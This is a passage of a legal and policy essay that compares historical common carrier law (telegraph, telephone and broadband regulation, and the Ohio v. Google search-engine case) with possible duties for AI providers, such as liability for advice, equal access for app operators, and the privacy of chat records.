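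Some state courts had sided with customers. In an Illinois case, an order to sell 100 shares had arrived as an order to sell 1,000. The judges held that the sender had already paid for correct transmission, so the company was charging again for a duty it owed. Gray replied that the basic price covered only transmission at the sender's risk. That is a good answer if customers can choose freely between two fair prices, but a weaker one if a dominant company sets both. Gray did not examine whether the extra charge reflected the cost of repeating a message.

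Under *Primrose*, a company may have to serve everyone on equal terms without having to guarantee the result. A legislature can still impose both duties. An Iowa statute quoted in *Pendleton* made the owner of a telegraph liable for "all mistakes" that employees made in transmitting messages. So a law requiring AI providers to accept all users would leave open who pays when an assistant gets something wrong.

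### Western Union and the Associated Press

Like much of the American press, the *Call* depended on Western Union for its news as well as its messages. In 1866 Western Union merged with its major rivals. Blondheim estimates in *Rehearsal for media regulation* that the merger gave it more than 90 percent of the business. The company was closely allied with the Associated Press, a coalition of regional newspaper associations led by one in New York. Blondheim agrees with contemporaries who called the two "a double-headed monopoly". Few Americans sent telegrams, but nearly everyone who read a newspaper read Associated Press reports.

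The rules on impartial transmission did little about this alliance. New York's exception allowed arrangements with newspapers, and its wording did not require a company to offer every newspaper the same arrangement. A rule about the order of messages also did not affect what the Associated Press chose to report.

Suspicion of both companies grew after the presidential election of 1876, in which the Republican Rutherford Hayes narrowly defeated the Democrat Samuel Tilden after a long dispute over the returns from a few states. The telegraph affected what politicians did on election night. Hoogenboom's *Disputed Election* describes a Republican politician telegraphing party leaders in four states to be vigilant. Shortly after six in the morning, an editor of the *New York Times* hurried to Republican headquarters to report that Associated Press dispatches gave Florida and Oregon to Hayes. The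 telegraph could have these effects without any favouritism by the telegraph company.

The more serious charges were that the Associated Press slanted its news towards Hayes, and that Western Union let Hayes's allies read Democratic telegrams. There were grounds for suspicion, since a leading Associated Press manager, William Henry Smith, was Hayes's close friend. American Heritage reports that copies of private telegrams from Western Union's files reached the press a few years later and revealed that Democrats had tried to bribe the boards that certified the votes. Republicans had also sent men south with money, but the leak embarrassed only the Democrats. The leak does not prove that Western Union passed on telegrams during the dispute, because Congress had obtained many of them before they reached the press, and the copies could have come from someone outside the company.

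### Who could read a telegram

Americans were used to private letters. The American Historical Association's *Chronology of the History of US Communications Regulation* (2025) dates a ban on surveillance of personal correspondence to the Post Office Act of 1792. A sender could seal a letter, but a telegraph clerk had to read a message to send it, and telegraph offices kept copies.

States therefore made it a crime to reveal the contents of telegrams. The Iowa statute made it a misdemeanour for an employee to make a message's contents known to anyone except the addressee or the addressee's agent or attorney. That wording would cover a clerk who showed a telegram to a newspaper, but apparently not one who secretly used its contents to buy shares.

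Such laws were also hard to enforce against the head of the company. After the financier Jay Gould took control of Western Union in 1881, people suspected him of reading his competitors' telegrams. Lasar (2011) writes that nobody could ever prove it, and that the company's ties to the Associated Press would have made it difficult to expose. Holt had worried about carriers because their wrongdoing, too, was hard to prove. A speculator who learned from a telegram that a rival was about to buy wool could profit from the information and leave the telegram untouched, so Gray's claim that a telegram could not be embezzled was true only of the paper and the signals.

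A law against disclosure might seem to prohibit a telegraph company from obeying a government demand for telegrams. Congressional committees investigating the 1876 election demanded telegrams in bulk, and Western Union resisted before handing them over. Thomas Cooley, a Michigan judge and legal writer, argued in 1879 that telegrams deserved the same protection as letters because people used both for the same private purposes. Others argued that telegrams were no different from ordinary business papers, which a witness could not refuse to produce.

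The Missouri Supreme Court took a middle course in *Ex parte Brown* (1880), after a local Western Union manager refused to give a grand jury all the telegrams that certain people had exchanged over more than a year. The court held that telegrams had no special privilege and that the state's secrecy law did not block a proper subpoena. But it freed the manager because the demand did not identify particular messages and amounted to a general search. The ruling protected customers from broad demands, though they still depended on the company to resist on their behalf. Users of AI assistants depend on providers in a similar way when their chat records are demanded.

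### When the company writes the reply

Primrose could prove that Western Union had made a mistake because one office in Kansas had a copy with "bay" and the next had a copy with "buy". An AI assistant's reply has no original to compare it with. If an assistant advised the woman with the credit card debt to accept the 14 percent loan, she would have to show that the advice was bad, and a court would need some standard of competent advice to judge it by. Repeating the question would not help her much either, because the model might make the same mistake twice or give two different answers with no indication of which was right.

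Several of Gray's reasons for limiting liability are also weaker for an AI provider. Primrose used a code, but the woman has to describe her debts in plain language to get a useful answer. The provider's system therefore receives the facts that make a loss foreseeable, even if no employee reads them. Western Union gained nothing by turning "bay" into "buy", whereas a provider that took money from lenders could profit from a bad recommendation. But Gray's point about price is still strong. A company that charges little or nothing for an answer cannot insure every decision that someone bases on it, and strict liability might lead it to refuse all financial questions.

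Telegraph companies also had some protection when a customer sent a libel. In a 1940 ruling that Ray cites, a federal appeals court explained that a company needed this immunity to serve the public quickly. In Ray's view, the immunity followed from the duty to carry everyone's messages. An AI provider could not rely on the same reasoning for a libel that its own model wrote, even if the law required it to accept the user's question.

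Impartiality is also harder to define for an assistant than for a telegraph company. A telegraph company could treat two customers equally by charging them the same price and sending their words unchanged, in the order they arrived. Two people who ask an assistant about a loan may need different advice, and the model has to choose what to tell each of them. That choice is closer to the work of the Associated Press than to that of Western Union. A rule modelled on New York's could stop a provider from serving favoured customers first, but it would not stop the assistant from leaving a cheaper credit union out of its loan advice.

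## Telephone and broadband: which services count as carriage

The Communications Act of 1934 put telegraph and telephone companies under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress took much of the Act's wording from the railroad laws. With many amendments, it is still the main American statute on carriers of messages. A company owes the Act's carrier duties only if its service fits a legal definition, and regulators and courts have argued for decades about which internet services fit that definition.

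### What a telephone company owes its customers

Section 201 of the Act requires a carrier to provide service "upon reasonable request" and to keep its charges and practices "just and reasonable". Carriers may charge different prices for different classes of message, and the listed classes still include "repeated", "unrepeated" and "press", the distinctions at issue in the cases over Frank Primrose's telegram and the *Lincoln Daily Call*'s news reports.

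Section 202 prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in connection with a "like communication service". It also prohibits undue preferences for any person, class of persons or place. A customer who complains must therefore show that someone else got better terms for a similar service.

A carrier can also harm its customers by withdrawing service. Under section 214, the U.S. Code's *Extension of lines or discontinuance of service*, a carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community" until the FCC certifies that the public will not suffer. Congress added this rule in 1943. It covers service to a community or part of one, so it does not protect a single customer whose line the company cuts off. It also exempts equipment changes that leave the service as good as before.

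A similar rule for AI would require a provider to get permission before withdrawing a model on which many businesses had built products. The provider and those businesses would then argue about whether the replacement was as good, which is harder to judge for a model than for a telephone line. Providers also replace models far more often than telephone companies replace networks. A duty to give several months' notice would protect most of these businesses and burden providers less than a duty to ask permission.

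Congress added section 222, *Privacy of customer information*, to the U.S. Code in 1996. A telephone company knows whom its customers call, how often and from where. It may use this information in identifiable form only to provide the service that produced it, or something necessary to that service, unless the customer agrees or the law requires another use. The section makes exceptions for billing, fraud and emergencies. The customer can also order the company, in writing, to give the information to anyone she names.

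Section 222 also applies between carriers. A carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information in order to serve it may not use that information for its own marketing. Operators might want the same protection, because a provider can learn a lot about an operator's business from the requests the operator's product sends.

Section 222's definition of customer information covers usage and bills but not what people say on the telephone. A law that copied this definition for AI would miss the most sensitive material, the text of the chats. Even for telephone companies, the reach of section 222 is unsettled. The FCC extended its data breach reporting rules to other kinds of personal information, and a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the change in August 2025. The FCC's authority under section 222 was among the issues, according to the State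 Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025). In 2026 a majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case, according to the order in *Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al*.

All these duties assume that the customer can pay and that a line reaches her house. The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* describes *universal service* as the principle that all Americans should have access to communications services. Under Section 254 of the U.S. Code, carriers pay into a fund that supports service in rural areas and for people on low incomes, and schools and libraries get discounts. The law defines universal service as "an evolving level" of telecommunications. In deciding what to include, the FCC must consider, among other things, whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, and whether a substantial majority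 of households already buy it.

Universal service is separate from equal treatment, and a legislature could adopt it for AI without the other duties of common carriers. It could pay for schools to use an assistant while leaving the provider free to decide what the assistant will answer. But the program would need funding, and Congress could not assume that AI providers would pass the cost on to customers as easily as telephone companies do through monthly bills.

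### Thomas Carter's radio

Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network. Someone at a base station put a telephone handset into a cradle, and the device passed sound between the handset and the radio, so a worker in an oil field could talk to anyone with a telephone. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, warned customers that they could lose their service for using one, because its tariff prohibited attachments it had not supplied. This rule protected AT&T from competitors, although published tariffs had earlier protected small railroad shippers from secret prices.

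Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC. In *Carterfone* (1968), the FCC ruled that the ban violated sections 201 and 202. It was unreasonable because it excluded harmless devices, and discriminatory because AT&T allowed its own equipment to do the same job. AT&T could still exclude devices that actually damaged the network, and it could propose technical standards to prevent damage, but it could no longer justify a blanket ban by citing a general fear of damage.

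AT&T responded by requiring customers to rent a protective device for any outside equipment they wired to the line. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. In the 2024 essay *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence, then policy director of the U.S. Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote that the effects were large. The number of firms making telephone equipment nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence also credits the new policy with the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. Earlier versions of some of these existed, so the policy may instead have given them a mass market.

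An operator who wants access to a provider's model is in a position like Carter's. Suppose a provider refused to serve a budgeting app because the app might give reckless advice. Under a rule like *Carterfone*, the provider could set safety standards for such apps, but its own budgeting product would have to meet them too. These standards would be harder to write than those for telephones, because there is no test for reckless advice comparable to measuring whether a device puts too much voltage on a line.

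### Adult messages on the telephone

AT&T never claimed a right to choose what its customers said to each other. But the question of whether telephone companies could choose what they carried did arise when they began to offer recorded messages, which callers could pay to hear by dialling a special number. In *Carlin v. Mountain States Telephone* (1987), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered an Arizona telephone company's decision to stop carrying sexual messages from a firm named Carlin.

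The telephone company disconnected Carlin after a county prosecutor threatened to charge it under a law against distributing sexual material to minors. It then adopted a policy of keeping all adult entertainment, legal or not, off the recorded-message service. The court held that the disconnection violated the First Amendment, because the prosecutor's threat made it an act of the state. The First Amendment did not prohibit the policy, because a private business had chosen it, and the court found that Arizona's utility law did not prohibit it either. The court thought that, in running this service, the company was more like a small radio station than a common carrier.

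The decision concerned a separate service, through which one firm's recording reached many callers, and did not give telephone companies a right to cut off private callers for what they said. But it shows that a company can be a carrier for one service and have much more freedom in another, and that a ban on a whole category of lawful content may be allowed under a rule against discrimination. If a court treated an AI provider the same way, the provider could, for example, decline all requests for erotic fiction, as long as the choice was its own. A user would have a much stronger case if an official had threatened the provider into refusing.

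### Basic and enhanced services

By the 1960s businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the FCC had to decide whether companies that sold computing this way were carriers. It addressed the question in three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. The first tried to separate communications from data processing, but many services involved both. The second, in 1980, drew a distinction that has lasted.

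A *basic* service moved the customer's information and did nothing else to it that the customer would notice. Any service that did more was *enhanced*. It might change the content or format of what the customer sent, give her different information in return, or let her interact with information stored on a computer. The FCC regulated basic services as common carriage and did not regulate enhanced services.

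This arrangement made economic sense because telephone lines were mostly a monopoly, while almost any firm with a computer could sell enhanced services if it could get a line. The FCC therefore required telephone companies to sell transmission to these firms on the same terms as they gave their own enhanced services. For a time, it also required AT&T to keep its enhanced services in a separate subsidiary. The carriers' duties protected firms that sold enhanced services, and those firms owed no such duties themselves.

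AI providers have inherited this favourable position, but the reason for it applies less well to them. Lawrence notes that developing a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model on which many products are built, costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That cost is a serious obstacle to new competitors. The old distinction was between a concentrated business and one open to new competitors, and an AI provider may legally count as the open kind while having economics closer to the concentrated kind.

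### An assistant under the two definitions

Congress adopted the FCC's distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but renamed basic service *telecommunications service* and enhanced service *information service*. The current definitions are in the Communications Act on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site.

Telecommunications means sending information that the user has chosen, between points that she specifies, "without change in the form or content". A telecommunications service is an offer to do this "for a fee directly to the public". An information service is "the offering of a capability" to generate, acquire, store, transform, process, retrieve, use or make available information by means of telecommunications. A company is a common carrier under the Act only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

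The woman who asks an assistant about a 14 percent loan specifies one point, her own device, and in a loose sense another, the provider's computers. But she isn't using the provider to reach someone else, as she would use a telephone company. She chooses the information in her question but not in the reply, which is the part she wants. An assistant that returned her question "without change in the form or content" would be useless. If she uses a free version, the service may also fail the fee requirement, but the assistant would not be a telecommunications service even for a paying subscriber.

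A general AI assistant easily fits the definition of an information service. The model processes a user's question and generates a reply, the provider may store the conversation, and the assistant may retrieve information such as current loan rates from the web. Any one of these is enough if the provider offers the capability "via telecommunications", which it does because the question and reply travel over the internet. The result would be the same if the user telephoned the assistant. The telephone company would carry the call as a carrier, and the assistant would still be an information service.

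The leading recent decision on these definitions is the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), which concerned internet access providers and mentioned AI only in passing. The court said everyone agreed that companies offering content and services over the internet, such as Netflix and Google, provide information services. It quoted an FCC list of what these companies do, which included "machine learning capabilities". The court also remarked that computers do not generate ideas or thoughts "as such". That remark would not take an AI assistant outside the definition of an information service, because the court took "information" to mean knowledge put into a form such as text, and an assistant's reply is text.

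So current federal communications law does not make an AI provider a carrier. One advantage for users is that the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices against AI providers. That power does not cover common carriage.

### The net neutrality reversals

The definitions are much harder to apply to a company that connects a home to the internet. Supporters of *net neutrality* want such companies to carry all lawful internet traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or selling priority. A cable company that also sells television, for example, might want to slow down a competing video service. Reid notes that engineers designed the internet so that anyone could offer a new service without asking a network's permission. But each access company controls the path to its own subscribers, and websites cannot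 reach them any other way.

The FCC at first tried to protect neutrality without calling broadband providers carriers. In 2008 it ruled against the cable company Comcast for secretly slowing down file-sharing programs, and in 2010 it adopted general rules. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned the Comcast decision in 2010 and the main rules in 2014, holding in the later case that the FCC could impose such duties only on common carriers. The FCC would face the same obstacle if it tried to impose a carrier's duties on AI providers. It would need a new statute, such as one already drafted for AI on the model of section 202.

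After 2014 everything depended on the classification, which changed with the party in the White House.

| FCC decision | Class given to internet access | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable) | Information service | The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | The D.C. appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | The D.C. appeals court upheld it in 2019 |
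| 2024 | Telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

Courts could uphold opposite readings of the same words because of *Chevron* deference. Under this doctrine, if a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

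On 2 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit concluded that internet access is an information service. It relied mainly on the phrase "offering of a capability". The court reasoned that an access company offers an information service if it gives customers the ability to retrieve what others have stored, even if it doesn't process or retrieve anything itself. For example, a subscriber can watch a film stored on Netflix's computers because her access company connects her to them. The court also noted that the FCC had treated internet access as an information service for most of the time since 1996. And it thought it unlikely that Congress would have imposed heavy regulation in the same law in which it praised the internet for growing "with a minimum of government regulation". The court reached the same result for mobile internet access under a separate definition.

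The FCC reasonably objected that a telephone also lets people retrieve information from others, so on this reading telephone service might be an information service too, which would leave no carriers under the Act. The court replied that a telephone company only transmits what people say as they say it, while an internet user interacts with data stored on a computer. This distinction fits a conversation between friends better than it fits the recordings in *Carlin*, which callers retrieved by dialling a number. The court also said that voicemail and similar extras do not change the nature of telephone service because its core is plain transmission, but the FCC had said much the same about internet access.

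Even if the FCC had the better argument, AI assistants would still not be carriers. The FCC argued that internet access companies were conduits to information services such as search engines and online shops, and an assistant is another such service.

The FCC's 2024 order called internet access common carriage but declined to apply many of the usual duties, including rate regulation and published tariffs. By statute, the FCC may waive a duty when it is unnecessary and waiving it serves the public interest. Even within telecommunications law, then, a regulator could call a company a common carrier and require much less of it than judges had required of a railroad.

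### The states after the ruling

The 2024 rules never took effect, because the Sixth Circuit had suspended them while it considered the case. The law firm Perkins Coie therefore concluded that the ruling changed nothing in practice for consumers or businesses. The groups that had defended the rules announced in Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) that they would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

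State laws remain, including net neutrality laws in California, Washington, Oregon and Vermont and a New York law requiring affordable service for low-income households, according to Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What’s Next for Broadband Oversight?*. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had defended the federal rules, says that states cannot replace everything the FCC did. Universal service funding and connections between networks, for example, depend on federal authority.

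The federal classification has helped these state laws survive. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit allowed California to enforce its net neutrality law, reasoning that the FCC had given up its power to regulate internet access as carriage and so could not stop a state from regulating it that way. A state that imposed carrier-like duties on AI providers could make a similar argument, though Congress could override the state's law and the companies would raise constitutional objections.

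The federal government has since tried to use money to get what it could not get by classification. It offered California $1.42 billion for broadband on condition that the state stop enforcing several laws, including those on net neutrality, affordability and public safety, against the state's largest internet companies. In *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, van Schewick (2026) urged the state to challenge the condition in court. As an example of the danger, van Schewick cited Verizon's slowing of firefighters' mobile connection in 2018 while they were helping to fight what was then the largest wildfire in California's history.

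Johnson (2026) reports in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* that in November 2026 California accepted the federal broadband money but said it would stand behind its net neutrality laws. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* puts the state's allocation at $1.8 billion and reports that the state told the federal agency in charge it did not think it had to stop enforcing those laws. In the nineteenth century, companies that took public money or privileges often had to accept a duty to serve. Here the federal government attached the opposite condition, and the recipient was a state.

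### Telephony as a model for AI

Lawrence calls the comparison between telephony and generative AI "highly imperfect" but finds it useful. Both industries need a very large investment before they can serve their first customer, and each extra call or question then costs relatively little. Most people use the expensive part, the network or the model, through something cheaper to make, such as a telephone or an app. But Lawrence notes that a model, unlike a telephone network, produces content itself.

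The comparison is strongest for operators. Before its breakup, the Bell System had more than 85 percent of local telephone service and 82 percent of the market for telephone equipment. It used its control over the lines to keep other firms out of the equipment business, where competition should have been easy. Its local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer in 1982, but only 58 percent four years later, after AT&T had given them up under a settlement with the government. Lawrence worries that AI developers could control apps similarly, through app stores and restrictive licences, and suggests that standard interfaces might help. An operator could then switch providers more easily if its current one raised prices or copied its product.

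A standard interface could not capture everything about how the model behind it behaves. A telephone made for one jack works with any other, but an app that performs well with one model may perform badly with another, even if both accept requests in the same format. The app's operator would still have to test and adjust it before switching models.

Lawrence does not argue for making AI providers common carriers, and some of the essay's evidence counts against doing so. Mobile telephone companies in the United States built separate networks at great expense, and Lawrence credits regular improvements in service to competition between them rather than to rules that made them share. If AI develops similarly, forcing providers to open their models to everyone might weaken their reasons to build better ones. This argument is less convincing for advice than for telephone service. A customer whose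 calls keep dropping soon notices and can change companies, but one who takes a bad loan on an assistant's advice may not learn for years that the advice was poor, so competition gives the provider less reason to improve it.

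## Ohio v. Google: is a search engine a carrier?

Federal communications law does not make information services carriers, but a state court can still apply the older judge-made law. On 8 June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued Google in Delaware County, asking the court to apply that law to Google's search engine. He argued that the owner of a railroad or an electric company has "to treat everyone the same". No other state had brought such a suit, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Files Landmark Lawsuit to Declare Google a Public Utility* (2021). Ohio lost in the trial court in 2025 and on appeal in 2026. The judges' reasons matter for AI because an assistant, like a search engine, answers questions from almost anyone.

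### The complaint

The Ohio Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2021) treated Google's dominance as a fact and did not ask the court to punish the company for it. The complaint put Google's share of searches in Ohio at over 88 percent in 2020. Rivals had trouble catching up because they could not undercut a free service on price, and every search gave Google more data to improve its results.

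Ohio objected that Google used this position to favor its own services. Someone who searched for a flight might see Google Flights in a prominent box above the ordinary results, even if a neutral ranking would have put it lower. Expedia and Orbitz could not get the same box. Placement matters because the top result gets nearly twice as many clicks as the next one. Ohio also cited a study that found almost 65 percent of searches in 2020 ended without a click to another website. Google replied that some of those people only wanted a weather forecast or a currency conversion, as MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results* reports. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but it does not explain why Expedia could not have a box.

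Ohio wanted the court to declare Google Search a common carrier and a public utility, and to order Google to stop giving its own products placements or features that competitors could not have. Under that order, Expedia would have had the right to buy a place in the results at the price Google charged its own travel service. George Rice, the oil refiner, had faced similar unequal treatment when he paid more than Standard Oil for the same rail trip. Travellers might have gained less than Expedia, because four paid boxes on a page are not obviously more useful than one.

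Ohio had a good case for treating Google like the businesses that owed heavier duties in the past. Most people looking for something online depend on Google, as travellers depended on inns. Searchers cannot see which results Google has moved down the page, just as shippers could not see what a carrier did with their goods. Google also competes with many of the websites that need it to reach customers, as coal-owning railroads competed with independent mines. J.D. Vance, then known as an author, supported the state in 2021 with a brief that likened Google to the telegraph and the telephone, according to MediaPost's *'Hillbilly Elegy' Author Urges Court To Declare Google A Common Carrier*.

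Parts of this argument apply to AI assistants. A provider may use what users write to improve its model, and it may sell products that compete with those its assistant could recommend. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compete with one another, and a user who distrusts one can ask another the same question. Ohio, by contrast, could say that nearly everyone used a single search engine.

### Who made the cargo

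Judge James Schuck, who heard the case in Delaware County, dismissed the public utility claim but let the carrier claim proceed in May 2022. The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) presented that decision as a sign that carrier law might cover Google. On 15 August 2025, however, Schuck granted Google summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Ohio appealed two weeks later. On 8 June 2026, three judges of the state's Fifth District Court of Appeals upheld the ruling in an opinion by Judge Andrew King.

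Under Ohio's common law, a common carrier is a business that transports people or property for hire and holds itself out as ready to serve everyone alike. Both courts held that Google met neither requirement.

Schuck found that Google does not transport anything for others. It builds a new results page for each query from information it has collected and organised, and an internet access company then delivers the page. Ohio conceded that the access company delivers it, according to passages Goldman quotes in *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*. Goldman, a law professor who has long opposed such suits, thought the point was obvious. On appeal, Ohio argued that Schuck had failed to see information as a good that can be transported, Perlman (2025) reports in *Ohio Asks To Revive Google Common Carrier Case*.

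King considered both the words a user sends to Google and the page Google sends back. He was willing to assume that Google had a duty to transmit the user's words faithfully, as a telephone company does. But Ohio was complaining about the page, which belonged to neither the user nor the websites listed on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* quotes his conclusion that traditional carriers "do not create the cargo they transport".

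This reasoning is persuasive for the page as a whole, but a little less so for the individual results, which often show a website's title and a few lines in its owner's words. Even then, Google only tells the searcher where the website is, and the searcher's internet provider fetches it. In this respect, Google is more like a directory publisher than a railroad. King thought that Gmail, Google's email service, looked more like a carrier than the search engine did, though he noted that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had questioned whether the doctrine applied even to Gmail.

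An AI assistant is less like a carrier than a search engine is. Suppose the woman with $8,000 of credit card debt searches for cheaper loans. The results page may include a link to a credit union, where she can read the terms herself. If she asks an assistant, the model writes its own paragraph about her choices, which may or may not mention the credit union. An assistant that searches the web first still selects what to use from each site and puts it in its own words.

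At the hearing in April 2026, King pointed out to Ohio's lawyer that ChatGPT and Gemini also produce answers to users' queries, and wondered whether a win for the state would open their providers to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). His later opinion gives AI providers a ready defence on this point.

The defence would not cover everything an assistant does. If the woman dictates a message to her lender and the assistant sends it word for word, the provider is doing roughly what Western Union did. A court could require the provider to send such messages faithfully without treating its advice as carriage. Courts have separated a company's services this way before, as in the *Carlin* case over recorded adult messages.

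### A service with no price

Ohio argued that Google was "common" because it returns results to any member of the public who makes a query. Schuck thought this missed the point, because Google decides which websites to crawl, how to rank them and what each user sees. In his view, a company that advertises its ability to distinguish between results does not offer to carry all of them indifferently.

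The Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, attacked this reasoning in a brief to the appeals court. Anyone can search without an account, and any website can appear in the results without a contract. A bus company that chooses its routes and an innkeeper who sets rules for guests are both still open to the public. The institute's *Amicus Brief Urges Ohio Court of Appeals to Uphold State’s Authority* (2025) warns that if any exercise of judgment made a business private, it would be nearly impossible to regulate any business as a common carrier.

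Google answered that a search engine has to choose which results to show, because one that returned every website matching a query would be "useless given the vast amount of information in the universe", according to court papers quoted in MediaPost's *Ohio AG Presses To Reinstate Suit Against Google Over Search Results*. The bus comparison works well for searchers, because choosing what to show people is different from choosing whom to serve. It works less well for websites, because they all want the top of the page and ranking them means treating them differently.

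King assumed that Google's terms of service would not by themselves justify refusing a query, and asked what a court could do if Google were a carrier. In his account, carrier law mainly concerns the relation between price and service, and judges ask whether a rate is reasonable. Google charges searchers nothing and earns its money from advertisers, so there was no rate to review. A court would instead have to supervise the content and order of the results, and the common law offered no model for doing that. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which supported Google, had warned Schuck that regulating the search engine as the state wanted would threaten businesses in Ohio, according to MediaPost's *Chamber Of Commerce Backs Google In Ohio Battle Over Search*.

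King's objection is more about remedies than about whether Google holds itself out as serving everyone. A court would struggle to supervise Google, but that doesn't show that Google turns anyone away. Carriers have also owed duties that had little to do with rates. Arthur Mitchell had paid a first-class fare, and his complaint against the railroad was about the car he had to sit in. But judges could compare two railway cars much more easily than they could decide where Expedia belongs on a page of search results.

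The objection is much weaker when an AI provider charges for its service. A court could ask whether a subscriber's monthly price is reasonable. Operators who use an API usually pay by the amount of text they send and receive, much as telegraph customers paid by the word. If a provider charged one budgeting app three times as much as another for the same model, a judge could ask whether a difference in cost explained the difference in price, as the Nebraska courts did for the two newspapers in Lincoln. The free version of an assistant, particularly one that carries advertising, is in the same position as Google Search.

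A provider's marketing could also count against it. A company that advertises its assistant as a tool for everyone, or whose chief executive compares intelligence to water and electricity, gives a court better evidence that it holds itself out as serving the public than a company that signs up customers one by one does. The provider would cite its usage policy, but judges have disagreed about whether such terms make a service less public.

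None of this would be enough under King's opinion, because a company has to pass both tests. A paid assistant open to all would still write its own answers, so it would fail the test of carriage. A duty to charge fair rates also would not stop the assistant from favouring a lender in its advice.

### A matter for legislators

Ohio's remaining argument was that Google had become so important that its business was "affected with a public interest", the phrase the U.S. Supreme Court used in *Munn v. Illinois*. King did not dispute Google's importance. But *Munn* upheld a price limit set by a legislature, and the Ohio legislature had passed no law on search engines. In his view, the phrase explains why a legislature may regulate a dominant business, but judges must still apply the two tests, however powerful the company is.

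This gives courts a smaller role than supporters of carrier duties had hoped, but the division is sensible. To grant Ohio's request, a judge would have had to decide which Google features competitors could buy, at what price and for which searches. Chief Justice Waite gave a similar reason in 1886 for not dividing baggage cars among express companies.

King also suggested, without deciding, that federal law might block carrier duties for search engines, because Congress and the FCC have long distinguished information services from carriers. That suggestion is open to doubt, since the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its net neutrality law after the FCC stopped regulating internet access as carriage.

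Ohio may not take the case further. Yost left office, and the Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026) shows that Andy Wilson had become attorney general by 18 June 2026. Goldman, in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, guessed that the suit had been Yost's personal quest and that his successor would drop it. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026) does not mention the case between early August and 29 October, but it lists only highlights, so an appeal may still have been filed.

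The decision comes from one of Ohio's regional appeals courts. Courts in other states are free to disagree, but so far they have little reason to. King cited a 2026 ruling by a federal court in Virginia, *Richards v. Google*, which also rejected the claim that Google Search is a common carrier. Goldman half-jokingly predicts a second round of lawsuits over AI outputs, now that Google puts AI summaries on its results pages. It would be harder to argue that Google is acting as a carrier when it provides those summaries than when it provides the links Ohio sued over.

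### The First Amendment limit

King also warned that if a legislature took up his suggestion and made Google a common carrier, the law would compel Google to display or promote speech it would rather leave out, and so would "trigger" First Amendment scrutiny. He left room for narrow laws that promote transparency or deal with demonstrable harms. Goldman notes that King tells the state to ask its legislature but then suggests that the legislature may not have the power either.

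King relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 decision on Florida's and Texas's social media laws. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws might cover, such as private messages. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also gave guidance about Facebook's main feed and YouTube's home page. She wrote that a company creates its own expressive product when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government may not force it to change the mix to "un-bias" the result. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded this part of the opinion as non-binding.

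Kagan's majority opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users seem to want, without applying any standards of the company's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, questioned whether a person with First Amendment rights has chosen what to remove when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful.

The Court had been more tolerant of access rules for cable television. In 1992 Congress required cable systems to reserve some of their channels for local broadcast stations. The cable companies argued that this "must-carry" rule took away their choice of programmes. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the Court decided in 1994 that the rule did not depend on what the stations said, so it applied a less demanding test. It upheld the rule five to four in 1997. The cable company controlled the only cable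 into most subscribers' homes and could cut off a competing station at will. It also mostly passed on programmes as it received them, so viewers were unlikely to mistake a local station's views for its own.

Texas wanted to change the balance of opinions on social media, whereas Congress wanted must-carry to keep free broadcast television alive. This difference helps Ohio more than King's opinion suggests. He described the suit as an attempt to regulate speech, but a rule that lets Expedia buy the same box that Google Flights gets concerns competition, not anyone's opinions. Must-carry was largely about competition too. The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief* argues that equal access rules raise no First Amendment problem for Google. The weak point in Ohio's case is that Google has no empty channels to set aside. It would have to rearrange a page it composes itself, and a searcher who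 wanted another website might have to scroll past Expedia to find it.

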